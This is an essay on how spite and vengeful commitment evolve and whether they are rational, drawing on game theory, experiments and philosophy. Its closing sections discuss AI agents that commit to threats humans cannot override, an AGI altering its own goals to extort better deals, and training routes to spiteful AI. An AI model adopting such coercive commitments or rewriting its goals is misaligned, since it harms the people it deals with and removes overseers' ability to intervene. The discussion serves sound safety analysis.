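For spite to evolve, the victim must be less related to the attacker than average, and the harm must be large compared with the attacker's loss. The attacker gets nothing back, but the gene for spite spreads because the victims, who rarely carry it, leave fewer offspring to compete with carriers.

This condition is hard to meet because few individuals are much less related to the attacker than average. Attackers are fully related to themselves (*r* = 1), and relatedness averages zero over the whole population, so the other *N* − 1 members have an average relatedness to the attacker of −1/(*N* − 1). In a population of 50, this is about −0.02, so an attack on a random member has to harm the victim more than 49 times as much as it harms the attacker. Rejecting 1 euro out of 4 costs the responder 1 euro and the proposer 3, a ratio that would be enough only in a population of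 fewer than four people. Biologists have still found some likely cases of spite. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) mention red fire ants, a parasitic wasp and certain bacteria in *Prejudice driven spite*.

A vengeful temper that benefits its owner by deterring people is not spite in Hamilton's sense, because Hamilton's spite leaves the actor worse off. Such spite can evolve without deterrence, so nobody has to foresee the attack or treat the attacker better because of it.

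### Fair offers from a spiteful population

Spite can also spread among unrelated people if those who practise it meet people unlike themselves more often than they would by chance. In *The evolution of fairness through spite*, Forber and Smead (2014) study this in a small ultimatum game. Suppose the proposer has 10 euros to divide and can offer only 5 or 1, and each pair plays twice so that each person proposes once. The table shows what each strategy earns against the others.

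| Strategy | Against selfish | Against spiteful | Against soft | Against fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: offers 1, accepts anything | 10 | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Spiteful: offers 1, rejects 1 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 5 |
| Soft: offers 5, accepts anything | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Fair: offers 5, rejects 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

A spiteful player who meets a selfish one gives up 1 euro to deprive the other of 9. If players meet at random and nearly all are selfish, the selfish players earn about 10 euros and the few spiteful ones earn 9, so spite dies out. If instead each player meets someone with a different strategy with probability *r* (not relatedness), and otherwise meets someone at random, selfish players run into spiteful ones more often. They then earn about 10 − 9*r*, so spite spreads once *r* exceeds 1/9.

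Offering 5 euros protects a proposer against spiteful rejection, because rejecting the offer would cost the responder as much as the proposer and leave the responder no further ahead. Forber and Smead ran 10,000 simulations from random starting populations for each value of *r*.

| *r* | Ended all selfish | Ended as a mix of soft and fair | Ended as a mix of soft and spiteful | Average share of fair offers |
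|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 34% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 24% | 76% | 44% |

At 0.15, fair offers are twice as common as when players meet at random, although slightly more than half of the players in the soft and spiteful mix are spiteful. When Forber and Smead added rare random mutations, the mix of soft and fair players no longer lasted, and only populations with many spiteful players kept making many fair offers.

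Rejecting offers does not work as a commitment in Forber and Smead's model, because nobody can recognise a spiteful player and so spiteful players get no better offers than soft ones. Spiteful players also keep making unfair offers and rejecting those they get from each other. Forber and Smead conclude that spite survives because it hurts rivals more than it hurts the spiteful, and that the threat of punishment does not sustain this mix of players.

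The model shows that fair offers can become common without fair-minded punishers, but only if unlike players meet often. It also keeps *r* the same however rare spite is. If one player in 100 were spiteful and *r* were 0.15, that player would have to play about 16 games for every game a selfish player plays. Forber and Smead suggest that small groups of early humans might have produced the necessary contact, but the fact that people can't play against themselves would be enough on its own only in groups of fewer than ten.

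### Paying to destroy other people's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, tested 116 people at Warwick University in groups of four. Players first gambled with money from the experimenters. Two players in each group got larger stakes and an extra gift because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone could then anonymously destroy the others' money, paying between 2 and 25 pence for each pound destroyed.

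Of the players, 62.5 percent did so, and the average player lost almost half of what they had earned. Players without the gift mostly attacked those who had received it, and reacted more strongly to the gift than to money won by gambling. This looks like a response to unfairness, but the experimenters were to blame for the unfairness, not the players who lost money.

Some of the favoured players attacked because they expected the others to attack them. One wrote, "So I fried them first". In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo weakened this motive by carrying out the decisions of only one player, chosen at random after everyone had decided, but almost half still destroyed money.

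Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, removed the unfair gifts as well. They paid 40 students in Tilburg to evaluate magazine advertisements, and after each round let them destroy up to 80 cents of a partner's pay. In one version, partners could see what had happened, and 8.5 percent of decisions were destructive. In the other, random losses made deliberate destruction hard to detect, and the figure rose to 39.4 percent. Students who had earned little in a round did not destroy more, so a dislike of inequality probably doesn't explain their behaviour. But destroying money was free, so the experiment does not show that people will make a sacrifice to harm someone.

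In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) had people play a single round in which they could pay to destroy another person's money. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of such experiments, report that the victim lost five times what the destroyer paid. They also report that 25.8 percent of people destroyed money when the loss could be blamed on chance, compared with 10 percent when it could not. More than half of those who destroyed money when chance could be blamed expected the other person to destroy theirs.

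Fear seems to explain much of this destruction. In a related game, players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to retaliate. The destruction rate was 77.8 percent when both players could do this and zero when only one could. In other experiments that Jeon and Mago describe, between 4 and 15.5 percent of people attacked someone who could not harm them. A reputation for spite would be dangerous when both players can attack, because it would give the other player a reason to attack first.

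Secrecy also counts against deterrence as an explanation. Crockett's participants punished unfair trustees most when the trustees would find out, but people in these experiments harmed innocent strangers most when the victims could not tell who had done it, so the harm could not earn them a fearsome reputation. The commitment theory can help explain why people rarely destroy money openly, since victims in Tilburg retaliated immediately, but not why they do it in secret.

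Sharing the blame has a similar effect. *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues) found that people harm others at their own expense more often when they decide as part of a group. According to Jeon and Mago, the rate rose from about 4 to 13 percent. Some people also seem to be consistently spiteful. *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012) repeatedly let people harm strangers secretly and at no cost to themselves. Most either did no harm or did as much as they could.

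### How spite could spread by imitation

People might copy spite even if it leaves them worse off, because they often judge success by comparison, and a spiteful person can look successful next to their victims.

Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, simulated this with populations of 50 agents. In each round, every agent chose another to visit. For example, an ordinary meeting might give both agents 1 point, while a spiteful agent gives up 0.2 points to make the other lose 0.8. Agents learned to visit those who had treated them well, and occasionally copied someone with a higher average payoff per meeting.

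All agents soon learned not to visit spiteful agents, but they couldn't stop spiteful agents from visiting them. A spiteful agent who visited only ordinary agents averaged 0.8 points. An ordinary agent who had two ordinary meetings and one spiteful visitor averaged (1 + 1 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.73, and would then copy the visitor because it had the higher average. In a simplified version of the model, spite can spread from a single agent and take over if it harms the victim more than three times as much as it harms the attacker.

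This result depends heavily on what agents copy. The ordinary agent earned 2.2 points in total and the attacker only 0.8, so spite quickly died out when Fulker and colleagues let agents copy those with the highest total. With a rule closer to biological reproduction, spite still took over fairly often, but less reliably. People can probably see a neighbour's total wealth more easily than the average result of the neighbour's dealings, so imitation may spread spite less readily than in the main simulations.

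Forber, Smead and their colleagues think punishment may have grown out of spite. People who already harmed their rivals would only have had to start aiming the harm at those who broke a rule. This could help the commitment theory explain how punishers survived while they were still too rare for anyone to expect punishment. But it is only a hypothesis, and it requires the special conditions under which spite can spread.

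### Prejudice against outsiders

Patra and colleagues add prejudice to the ultimatum game. Players are either prejudiced or unprejudiced, and prejudiced players treat each other as their own group. They raise low offers and reduce high demands with each other, but do the opposite with everyone else. Each player also has a high or low offer and a high or low demand, so there are eight strategies.

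Suppose players are dividing 10 euros, and a spiteful player makes a low offer of 1 euro but demands a high share of 5. Prejudice leads players to offer more to members of their own group and demand less from them. If it shifts each amount by 1.50 euros, two prejudiced spiteful players in the same group offer each other 2.50 but demand 3.50, so they never reach a deal. If it shifts each amount by 2.50, they offer 3.50 and demand only 2.50, so they always do. They still reject low offers from outsiders.

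The change happens at 2 euros, half the difference between the high and low amounts. In large simulated populations under strong selection, spite was rare below this threshold and jumped to about half the population above it. The jump did not occur when Patra and colleagues made players hostile to outsiders without favouring their own group, so spite apparently becomes common only when spiteful players have someone they can make deals with.

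The model assumes that players always recognise prejudice in others, so it leaves out people who would fake it to get better treatment. Patra and colleagues also defined groups by prejudice itself, whereas real prejudice usually concerns something else, like religion or politics. Some evidence suggests that such differences matter. In an American experiment that Jeon and Mago describe, people could reduce a stranger's income at no cost to themselves. About 11.5 percent did so when they knew nothing about the stranger, and more did when they learned the stranger's political party.

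### Threats that serve an extortionist

Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that a commitment to punish can evolve even if it makes outcomes less fair, as when a mafia boss collects protection money.

Suppose an extortionist demands 30 euros from a shopkeeper and would spend 10 euros to do 50 euros of damage if the shopkeeper refused. A shopkeeper who believes this does better to pay. Now suppose a thief wants to steal 30 euros from the shopkeeper, who would spend 10 euros to make the thief lose 50. A thief who believes this does better not to steal. The calculation is the same regardless of who owned the money, and in both cases the person who makes the threat ends up with the 30 euros without spending the 10.

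A mafia boss may not need anger for this, because burning down one shop frightens the owners of many others. But a robber who meets each victim only once would benefit from a temper that made the threat believable, as Jones did. The shopkeeper might also be too proud ever to pay, in which case both would lose. A shared sense of who owns what could prevent such clashes by settling who should give way. This may be why people usually get angry about wrongs and not about every refusal, but the commitment theory alone doesn't explain that pattern.

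### Can the target avoid the harm?

Even constant ill will can deter a low offer if a better offer would make harming the proposer too expensive. Suppose a responder in the 4-euro game always values each euro the proposer loses at 50 cents, however the proposer behaves. Rejecting an offer of 1 euro deprives the proposer of 3 euros. That is worth 1.50 to the responder and costs only 1, so the responder rejects the offer. Rejecting an offer of 2 euros is worth only 1 euro to the responder and costs 2, so the responder accepts. A proposer who knows this offers 2 euros, as they would to an angry responder. Ben's ill will failed to deter Ann because he gave up equally little by hurting her whether she shared or grabbed.

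Some real responders may reject low offers out of spite. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) found that the people who reject low offers include both a spiteful group and a fair-minded group, who also shared fairly when they alone decided how to divide the money. Proposers have the same reason to fear either group, so rejections alone do not show that a sense of fairness evolved.

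The commitment theory can therefore explain spite that others foresee and can avoid by giving way, including extortion. It can't explain why people secretly destroy a stranger's money, since the stranger has no way to prevent it. A desire to be better off than others explains that behaviour better, and Hamilton's condition and the network simulations describe when such a desire might spread. Commitment may partly explain attacks on people for belonging to the wrong group, since a group known for attacking outsiders may keep them off its land. But the victims usually can't change their group, so hostility between groups is the more natural explanation.

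## Would a rational agent choose to be vengeful, and then act on it?

Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbouring farmers who share a lane to the public road. Keeping it passable for a year costs 400 euros, which they split, and a passable lane is worth 1,000 euros to each. Ann could stop paying and still have a usable lane, because Ben would rather maintain it alone than lose it. Ben could threaten to let the lane fall apart if she stops paying. Both are selling their farms at the end of the year, so neither has a reputation to protect, and this time Ben isn't prone to anger.

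| Outcome | Ann ends with | Ben ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 800 | 800 |
| Ann stops, and Ben pays for everything | 1,000 | 600 |
| Ann stops, and Ben stops too | 0 | 0 |

Gauthier tells this story without the amounts in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). Suppose that Ann would see through a bluff, but that a sincere threat works nine times out of ten. Ben then gets 720 euros on average if he really intends to retaliate and 600 if he doesn't, so he should form the intention. But in the tenth case, Ann has already stopped. Ben now gets 600 euros if he pays for the lane himself and nothing if he carries out his threat, so he is better off abandoning the intention.

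In the evolutionary models, natural selection determines people's preferences, so nobody has to decide to be vengeful. A rational agent would have to make that decision knowing that it might later have to retaliate at a loss to itself. During the Cold War, when the threatened retaliation was nuclear, philosophers argued about whether this is possible.

### Right to intend, wrong to do

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to strike back. If the attack came anyway, striking back would kill many millions of innocent people and might even destroy the human race. Kavka is concerned with morality, not self-interest, but the country is in much the same position as Ben. If we accept that people should do whatever is most useful when enough is at stake, three paradoxes follow:

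1. It can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. We normally judge an intention by the act it leads to. But an intention to retaliate also affects what the other side does, and if it works, the act never happens.
2. A rational and morally good person cannot form this intention, because they know they would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. A vengeful person, who wants to punish the attacker whatever the harm to others, has no such difficulty.
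3. It can therefore be right for good people to corrupt themselves. Simply resolving to retaliate won't work, so they would need something like a re-education programme that left them caring more about retribution than about innocent lives.

Kavka expects the objection that bluffing would be easier, and replies that a person can bluff while trying to change. He also points out that someone who is already vengeful might do wrong by reforming. The third paradox in effect turns the commitment theory into advice that Ben should try to acquire a temper if he can't otherwise make his threat believable.

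Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agrees that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to fulfil it. He sees no contradiction, because forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, and a person may be right to do the first even though it leaves them ready to do the second, which would be wrong. Lewis describes such a person, for example an officer in a missile crew, as "a strange mixture of good and evil", and thinks we don't need a single verdict on them.

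Lewis calls these officers vengeful even though they formed the intention to retaliate in order to protect their country. He doesn't condemn vengefulness in general, since he thinks anyone who loves their country must be somewhat disposed to harm its enemies. But nuclear revenge would mostly kill people who had no say in the attack.

In a footnote, Lewis considers how people could implant an intention to retaliate in themselves. They would need to give themselves a desire strong enough to make them act. But retaliating would then satisfy one of their own desires, which seems to make it rational. Lewis answers that it would be rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire clashed with their other desires. If Ben made himself want Ann's loss more than he wanted 600 euros, letting the lane go would satisfy that desire but frustrate most of his others.

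### Gauthier's defence of retaliation, and his retreat

In 1984, Gauthier had argued that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. On this view, Ben should let the lane go. Gauthier thinks people should deliberate in whatever way makes their lives go best, considering both the choices it opens up and the acts it leads to.

He illustrates this with another puzzle of Kavka's. A rich scholar who is very good at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You will have the money before you need to drink, so Kavka thinks drinking would be irrational, which makes the intention hard to form. Gauthier thinks you should form the intention and then drink. He argues that you would, if necessary, spend the night tied to a couch with a tube of toxin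 in your mouth to get the million, so simply deciding to drink must be better.

By 1994, he had decided that this reasoning does not extend to a single threat. His new test is whether carrying out a plan leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Drinking the toxin passes, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Keeping a promise usually passes too. Suppose a farmer gets 5 from harvesting alone, 8 from exchanging help with a neighbour, and 10 from accepting help and then breaking his promise to return it. Keeping the promise still leaves him 3 better off than if he had never made it.

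Ben's threat fails the test because without it he would have had 600 euros, and if he carries it out he has nothing. Once Ann has stopped paying, he knows making the threat was a mistake. If he can foresee that he wouldn't carry it out, he can't sincerely make it.

Gauthier makes an exception for policies, such as a firm's policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Suppose Ben has the same dispute with ten neighbours and threatens them all. If nine give way, he ends up with 7,200 euros even after carrying out his threat against the tenth, compared with 6,000 if he had threatened nobody. Retaliating is then rational because the policy still leaves him better off.

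This exception doesn't cover what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats. Suppose Ben would also lose his farm, worth 100,000 euros, if he retaliated, but the threat failed only once in a thousand times. Making the threat would gain him about 99 euros on average. But if it failed, retaliating would lose him more than he could ever gain from ten neighbours, so he would not retaliate, and therefore could not sincerely make the threat. The revised theory permits small acts of revenge that belong to a profitable policy, but not the nuclear retaliation that Gauthier had earlier defended.

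### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues against the idea that if a disposition is useful, the acts it leads to are rational. He imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The other becomes a threat-ignorer, because it is pointless to threaten someone who is sure to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

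Gauthier once accepted that the threat-ignorer should refuse to give up his coconut and die, since he had good reason to acquire the disposition to ignore threats. Gauthier later required that the person still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit then adds to the example that the disposition had already saved the threat-ignorer's life, and that rescuers have just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition was clearly worthwhile, so even on the revised view he should refuse and die, although he would soon be free if he gave up the coconut.

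Gauthier could reply that a disposition has to be useful at the time of acting. But then a person who can secretly break a promise has no reason to keep it, and the point of his theory was to defend keeping such promises.

Parfit also describes a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational. But while insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and it's hard to believe that this is rational just because his insanity is useful.

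Parfit seems right about this. But Ann only needs to know whether Ben would retaliate, not whether retaliating would be rational. The dispute matters for the commitment theory because of Kavka's second paradox. If clear thinking prevents people from carrying out threats that would leave them worse off, they can become committed only by changing what they want or by giving up control.

### Does Frank's theory need constrained maximisation?

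In Gauthier's more general theory, constrained maximisation, an agent keeps to a disposition because having it benefits them, even when acting on it does not. In a prisoner's dilemma, constrained maximisers cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate, although they would gain more by cheating. They benefit from this disposition because other people can partly see who has it, and exclude cheats.

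Ross and Dumouchel (2004) argue in *Emotions as Strategic Signals* that Frank's theory of emotions fails because it depends on constrained maximisation. They accept the game theorist Ken Binmore's criticism that constrained maximisation makes no mathematical sense. The payoffs in a game are supposed to include everything the players care about. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and cheating a cooperative partner is worth 3. If loyalty leads a player to cooperate anyway, then mutual cooperation must be worth at least 3 to that player, so the original payoff of 2 was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that the players are then in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does.

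Sugden is more sympathetic in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, where he finds similarities between constrained maximisation and Schelling's work on how people coordinate. But even if Binmore is right, Frank's account of threats doesn't seem to need Gauthier's theory. Once Jones is angry about his briefcase, he prefers to press charges, and the thief can work this out by ordinary backward induction. Jones loses only money, which the indirect evolutionary approach counts separately from his preferences. Binmore's criticism does more damage to any version of the theory in which emotions hold people to bargains they would still prefer to break.

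Ross and Dumouchel want to save part of Frank's theory. They regard emotions as social signals whose meaning depends on culture, not as inner states. They think these signals help people settle which game they are playing. On this view, emotions can commit people in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. This may explain much of what an angry face does in an argument. It is less helpful in explaining why the men in Zurich paid to punish trustees who would never find out, because nobody received a signal.

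### What decision theories imply about threats

Decision theorists disagree about a similar question. In causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best consequences and treats everything the act can't affect as fixed. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted you would take both. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the choice can't change what is in the closed box.

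*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) defends a rival theory, in which agents choose as if they were setting the output of their own decision procedure. The predictor has worked out what that procedure would do, so its prediction varies with the choice. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking only the closed box yields $990,000 on average, and taking both yields $11,000.

This is one of several theories in which agents choose a policy, a plan for how to respond to whatever they observe. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) credits Gauthier's 1994 paper as a forerunner. In the lane example, Ann is the predictor. Suppose she correctly predicts Ben's response with probability *a*. If his policy is to retaliate, he earns 800*a* on average. If his policy is to pay for the lane himself, he earns 600*a* + 800(1 − *a*) on average, because she sometimes mistakes him for a retaliator.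 Retaliating is the better policy when *a* exceeds 0.8.

If Ben follows the best policy, he would then let the lane go after Ann stopped paying, even without anger or a contract to bind him. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this "costless commitment". In its example, someone stranded in the desert needs a driver to believe that they will pay on reaching town. A causal decision theorist would break the promise in town and so needs some way to be bound by it, while a functional decision theorist would pay without being bound. The advantage grows with the driver's ability to predict. The 0.8 in the lane example shows how accurate the prediction can need to be, but observers who judged responders from photographs did little better than chance.

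Ben also has to disregard the fact that Ann has already stopped paying. Retaliating can't make her start again, so if he takes this into account he will choose 600 euros over nothing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows that acting as you would have precommitted to act takes two changes. You have to choose between decision rules instead of individual acts, and you have to stop adjusting the choice to what you have observed. Gauthier rejected the second change in 1994, arguing that a threatener learns something when a threat fails. An agent that made both changes would carry out even an apocalyptic threat if the threat had been unlikely enough to fail when it was made, so Ben would lose his farm over the lane.

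The theories also differ about threats from others. Suppose the extortionist demands 30 euros from a shopkeeper and does 50 euros of damage if the shopkeeper refuses. A causal decision theorist pays. But suppose the extortionist threatens only shopkeepers he expects to pay, and predicts correctly with probability *a*. Shopkeepers whose policy is to pay then lose 30*a* on average, and those whose policy is to refuse lose 50(1 − *a*), so refusing is the better policy if *a* is above 0.625. Functional decision theorists therefore refuse to pay an extortionist who predicts well, and he rarely threatens them. If he threatened everyone regardless, functional decision theorists would do better to pay.

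| Situation | Causal decision theory | Policy-based theories |
|---|---|---|
| Making a threat | Only with some way to be bound by it | Also without one, if the target can predict the agent well enough |
| Carrying out a failed threat at a loss | No | Yes, if retaliating was the best policy |
| Facing a threat that is worse to defy than to obey | Give in | Refuse, if a policy of refusing prevents enough threats |

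Causal decision theorists agree that being committed would help. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, if someone is about to steal the source code of an agent that chooses act by act, the agent should pay for the chance to commit itself to refusing blackmail. The disagreement is over what to do when nobody has offered that chance.

### Preferences, delegates and decision rules

Ben could become committed by changing what he wants, by handing the decision to someone or something else, or by following a decision rule.

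| Source of the commitment | What happens after Ann stops | What would undo the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| A changed preference | Ben lets the lane go because he wants Ann to lose by it | The desire fades |
| A binding mechanism or delegate | Someone or something else closes the lane, whatever Ben now wants | Ben gets control back |
| A decision rule | Ben lets the lane go because retaliating was the best policy | Ben reconsiders what is best from now on |

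Only the changed preference makes Ben vengeful, because in the other two cases he need not want Ann to suffer. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes how an artificial agent might make this kind of commitment. If it had to divide $100 with someone, it could change its goals so that getting less than $80 would be terrible for it. The other side would then probably give it $80. The agent might also want to become immune to blackmail, but it would have trouble defining it. Insisting on $80 looks like blackmail and insisting on $50 looks reasonable, yet both are refusals to deal on other terms, as when a barista won't sell a coffee for less than $3.95. People already have a sense of what counts as a wrong, but a designer would have to give the agent one.

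In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling remarks that people hire thugs and sadists to collect extortion money or guard prisoners. Such employees will carry out a punishment even if their employer might see no point in it once the threat has failed. Economists call this strategic delegation. Kavka suggests that an agent could also rely on people eager to punish the offence, machines programmed to retaliate, or the agent's own altered future self.

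Suppose Ben puts a manager who hates people who don't pay their share in charge of the lane. This achieves nothing if Ben can dismiss the manager after Ann stops, because Ann knows he would do so to save his 600 euros. Ben has to give up control, and Ann has to know that he has. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine that will retaliate automatically for any nuclear attack, but keeps it secret, so the machine deters nobody and destroys the world when a mad American officer attacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an unconfirmed story that President Nixon had the CIA try to convince the Soviet Union that he was insane or often drunk. The aim would have been to make retaliation believable without a machine or a real change of preference.

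If Ben follows a decision rule, he still makes the choice himself and needs neither a sadist nor a machine. But Ann has to understand how he makes decisions, which is usually harder to show her than a contract or a furious manager.

### When would a designer build in retaliation?

A rational designer, whether a farmer choosing a manager or a government drafting a policy, would want retaliation only under certain conditions:

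- The other side finds out about the commitment before acting, and believes it.
- Good behaviour prevents the punishment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that conditional commitments can support the precise threats and promises that cooperation may need. A commitment to abandon the lane whatever Ann did would be as useless to Ben as constant ill will.
- The other side would lose more by being punished than by behaving well, and is still free to change course.
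- Deterrence gains more on average than failed threats lose. Ben gains 200 euros when a threat works and loses 600 when he has to carry one out, so it has to work more than three times out of four.
- Nothing less risky works as well. Lewis mentions pretending, leaving the other side uncertain, and staking one's reputation so that retaliating would serve a purpose.

Anger can meet these conditions, but so can other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that institutions without moral emotions also commit themselves, as when a government refuses to negotiate over hostages to discourage later kidnappings. But a reputation is no use to Ben, who is about to leave, so he needs something that will make him retaliate when he has nothing more to gain.

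The answer also depends on whose losses the designer counts. When Ben's threat works, Ann pays 200 euros that he would otherwise have paid, so their combined total is still 1,600. When it fails and he carries it out, they lose all 1,600. A designer who cared equally about both farmers would never build in this retaliation, however rarely the threat failed. Such a designer might still want retaliation against offences that destroy more than the offender gains, such as arson or a military attack. Designers who serve only one side will therefore want to build in retaliation more often than designers who care equally about everyone affected.

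### When both sides commit themselves

Ann can have a designer too. Suppose she makes herself unable to pay for the lane whatever Ben does, perhaps by tying up her money for the year. The table shows what each then gets, with Ann's amount first.

| | Ben free to choose | Ben committed to retaliating |
|---|---|---|
| Ann free to choose | 1,000 and 600 | 800 and 800 |
| Ann committed to not paying | 1,000 and 600 | 0 and 0 |

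If Ann commits herself first and Ben sees it, he has no reason to commit himself, and he pays for the lane. If Ben goes first, Ann keeps paying. If they commit themselves at the same time, neither has a lane. Ann's commitment helps her only if Ben learns of it in time, because if Ben were uncommitted, he would have let her have 1,000 euros anyway. If Ben can't tell whether she has already committed herself, he gains by committing himself only if the chance that she has is below one in four. Otherwise, he does better to accept 600 euros.

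Both farmers therefore have a reason to commit quickly and to ignore the other's commitment. This can end badly. In Parfit's island example, the threat-fulfiller and the threat-ignorer each chose sensibly, but both could die over a coconut. Policy-based decision theories don't remove the problem. If Ann's best policy depends on Ben's and his depends on hers, telling each to follow the best policy doesn't settle who should give way.

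With more than two players, people can also make threats against threats. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) analyses games in which players make unbreakable commitments in a fixed order. In one game, player A threatens player B to influence what B commits to. If player C commits first, C can cancel this threat with a counter-threat. If C commits last, A can ignore the counter-threat, because A and B have already committed. The order in which players commit can therefore matter more than the strength of their positions.

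*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses this danger as a "commitment race". It also points out that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate them to AI agents. But then no human can stop a commitment that turns out to rest on a mistake.

Two commitments to retaliate need not lead to conflict. If Ann and Ben each stop paying only when the other does, both keep paying, as long as each can see what the other has done. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes firms that have agreed to keep their prices high, and that punish cheating by cutting their own prices. If falling demand lowers the market price, each firm may think that another has cheated. They all retaliate, and the price cuts then continue like a feud. Firms that know this may sometimes let a price cut go unpunished, but if they do so too often, real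 cheats will take advantage.

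## Would artificial agents become vengeful?

Ben could consider when retaliation would be useful before he hired a vengeful manager. AI developers have less control, because nobody writes a modern system's preferences line by line. Developers train the system by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting its internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This process could produce a taste for harming others without anyone choosing it, much as natural selection may have produced anger.

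### Four routes to spite

Macé and colleagues, who count vengefulness as a kind of spite, describe four ways in which training could produce it.

A spiteful preference could survive because it works as a commitment. Suppose a developer trains many responders for the 4-euro game and keeps those that earn the most. If proposers adapt to each responder, the stubborn ones soon get better offers, so the developer keeps them. If the developer instead adjusts the responder after every game, each refusal lowers its score, and it could learn to accept. A spiteful preference can therefore survive this way only if opponents can recognise the commitment and training rewards results over many games.

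Spite can also raise an agent's relative score directly, even if nobody foresees it. Suppose each of two competing agents can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. An agent that learns from its own points will not do this. But if the developer keeps whichever agent finishes ahead, the attacker gains 2 points on its rival. In a tournament of 100 agents, the same attack would gain 2 points on one rival but lose a point to each of the other 98, so relative scoring favours spite mainly in small groups. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on their absolute scores instead.

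Systems that learn from people could copy their spite. Suppose a company trains a negotiating system on transcripts of human negotiators, some of whom wreck deals after an insult. The training rewards the system for doing what the humans did, so it learns to wreck deals after an insult too, whether or not this brings any benefit. Human negotiators also often overestimate how much their interests conflict with the other side's, and a system could copy that error.

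Finally, a system could learn something useful in training and apply it badly elsewhere. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would respond to a single defection by defecting forever. Nobody defects in training, so the threat is never carried out and its severity is never penalised. After release, an agent could mistake one move for a defection and stop cooperating permanently. Training might also produce a general preference for harming defectors, because that is easier to learn than how to calculate when punishment helps.

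If spite works as a commitment, a system without it might get worse offers. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because other agents often won't know how spiteful a system is. But spite that nobody can detect wouldn't earn better offers during training either, so the same reasoning makes it less likely that training would produce spite because it works as a commitment.

### Agents that learn from rewards

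In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from the scores its actions earn. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which such agents could choose their partners and learned to avoid defectors or retaliate against them, much as in tit for tat.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, trained agents that could punish each other at a loss to themselves. Each agent estimates whether another has defected and how seriously, and punishes with a probability that changes as it learns. This reduced wasteful punishment and increased cooperation. It is a good way to train agents to use punishment as a tool, but these agents learn to stop punishing when it doesn't work, whereas a vengeful agent would continue.

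*Normative Feeling* (Anagnou, Polani and Salge, 2025) simulated the evolution of agents with a simple mood that could influence how much they took from a shared food supply. Agents that only competed for food evolved to eat more in a bad mood and used up the supply, but when agents could also punish greedy eaters, they evolved to eat less in a bad mood. The same emotion-like state can therefore lead to greed or restraint, depending on the environment. However, the main result concerns how agents respond to punishment, not what makes them punish, and punishers lost only a tenth as much energy as their targets.

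A related experiment used written rules instead of training. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had six copies of the language model GPT-OSS-120B play a public goods game. In one version, the agents proposed rules and voted on them. In another, they played under the best of many sets of rules that an automated search had tested beforehand. These rules included paying 1 token to punish anyone who contributed less than the maximum. The agents that voted on their own rules never proposed costly punishment in 30 runs.

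This looks like a small version of the commitment theory, in which selection produces a willingness to punish that deliberation does not. But only ten of the 30 runs used the public goods game, and the voting agents did propose penalties, such as a 5 percent charge for low contributions. The game also removed the poorest player every ten rounds, so taking 3 tokens from a rival could help a punisher survive even if it deterred nobody.

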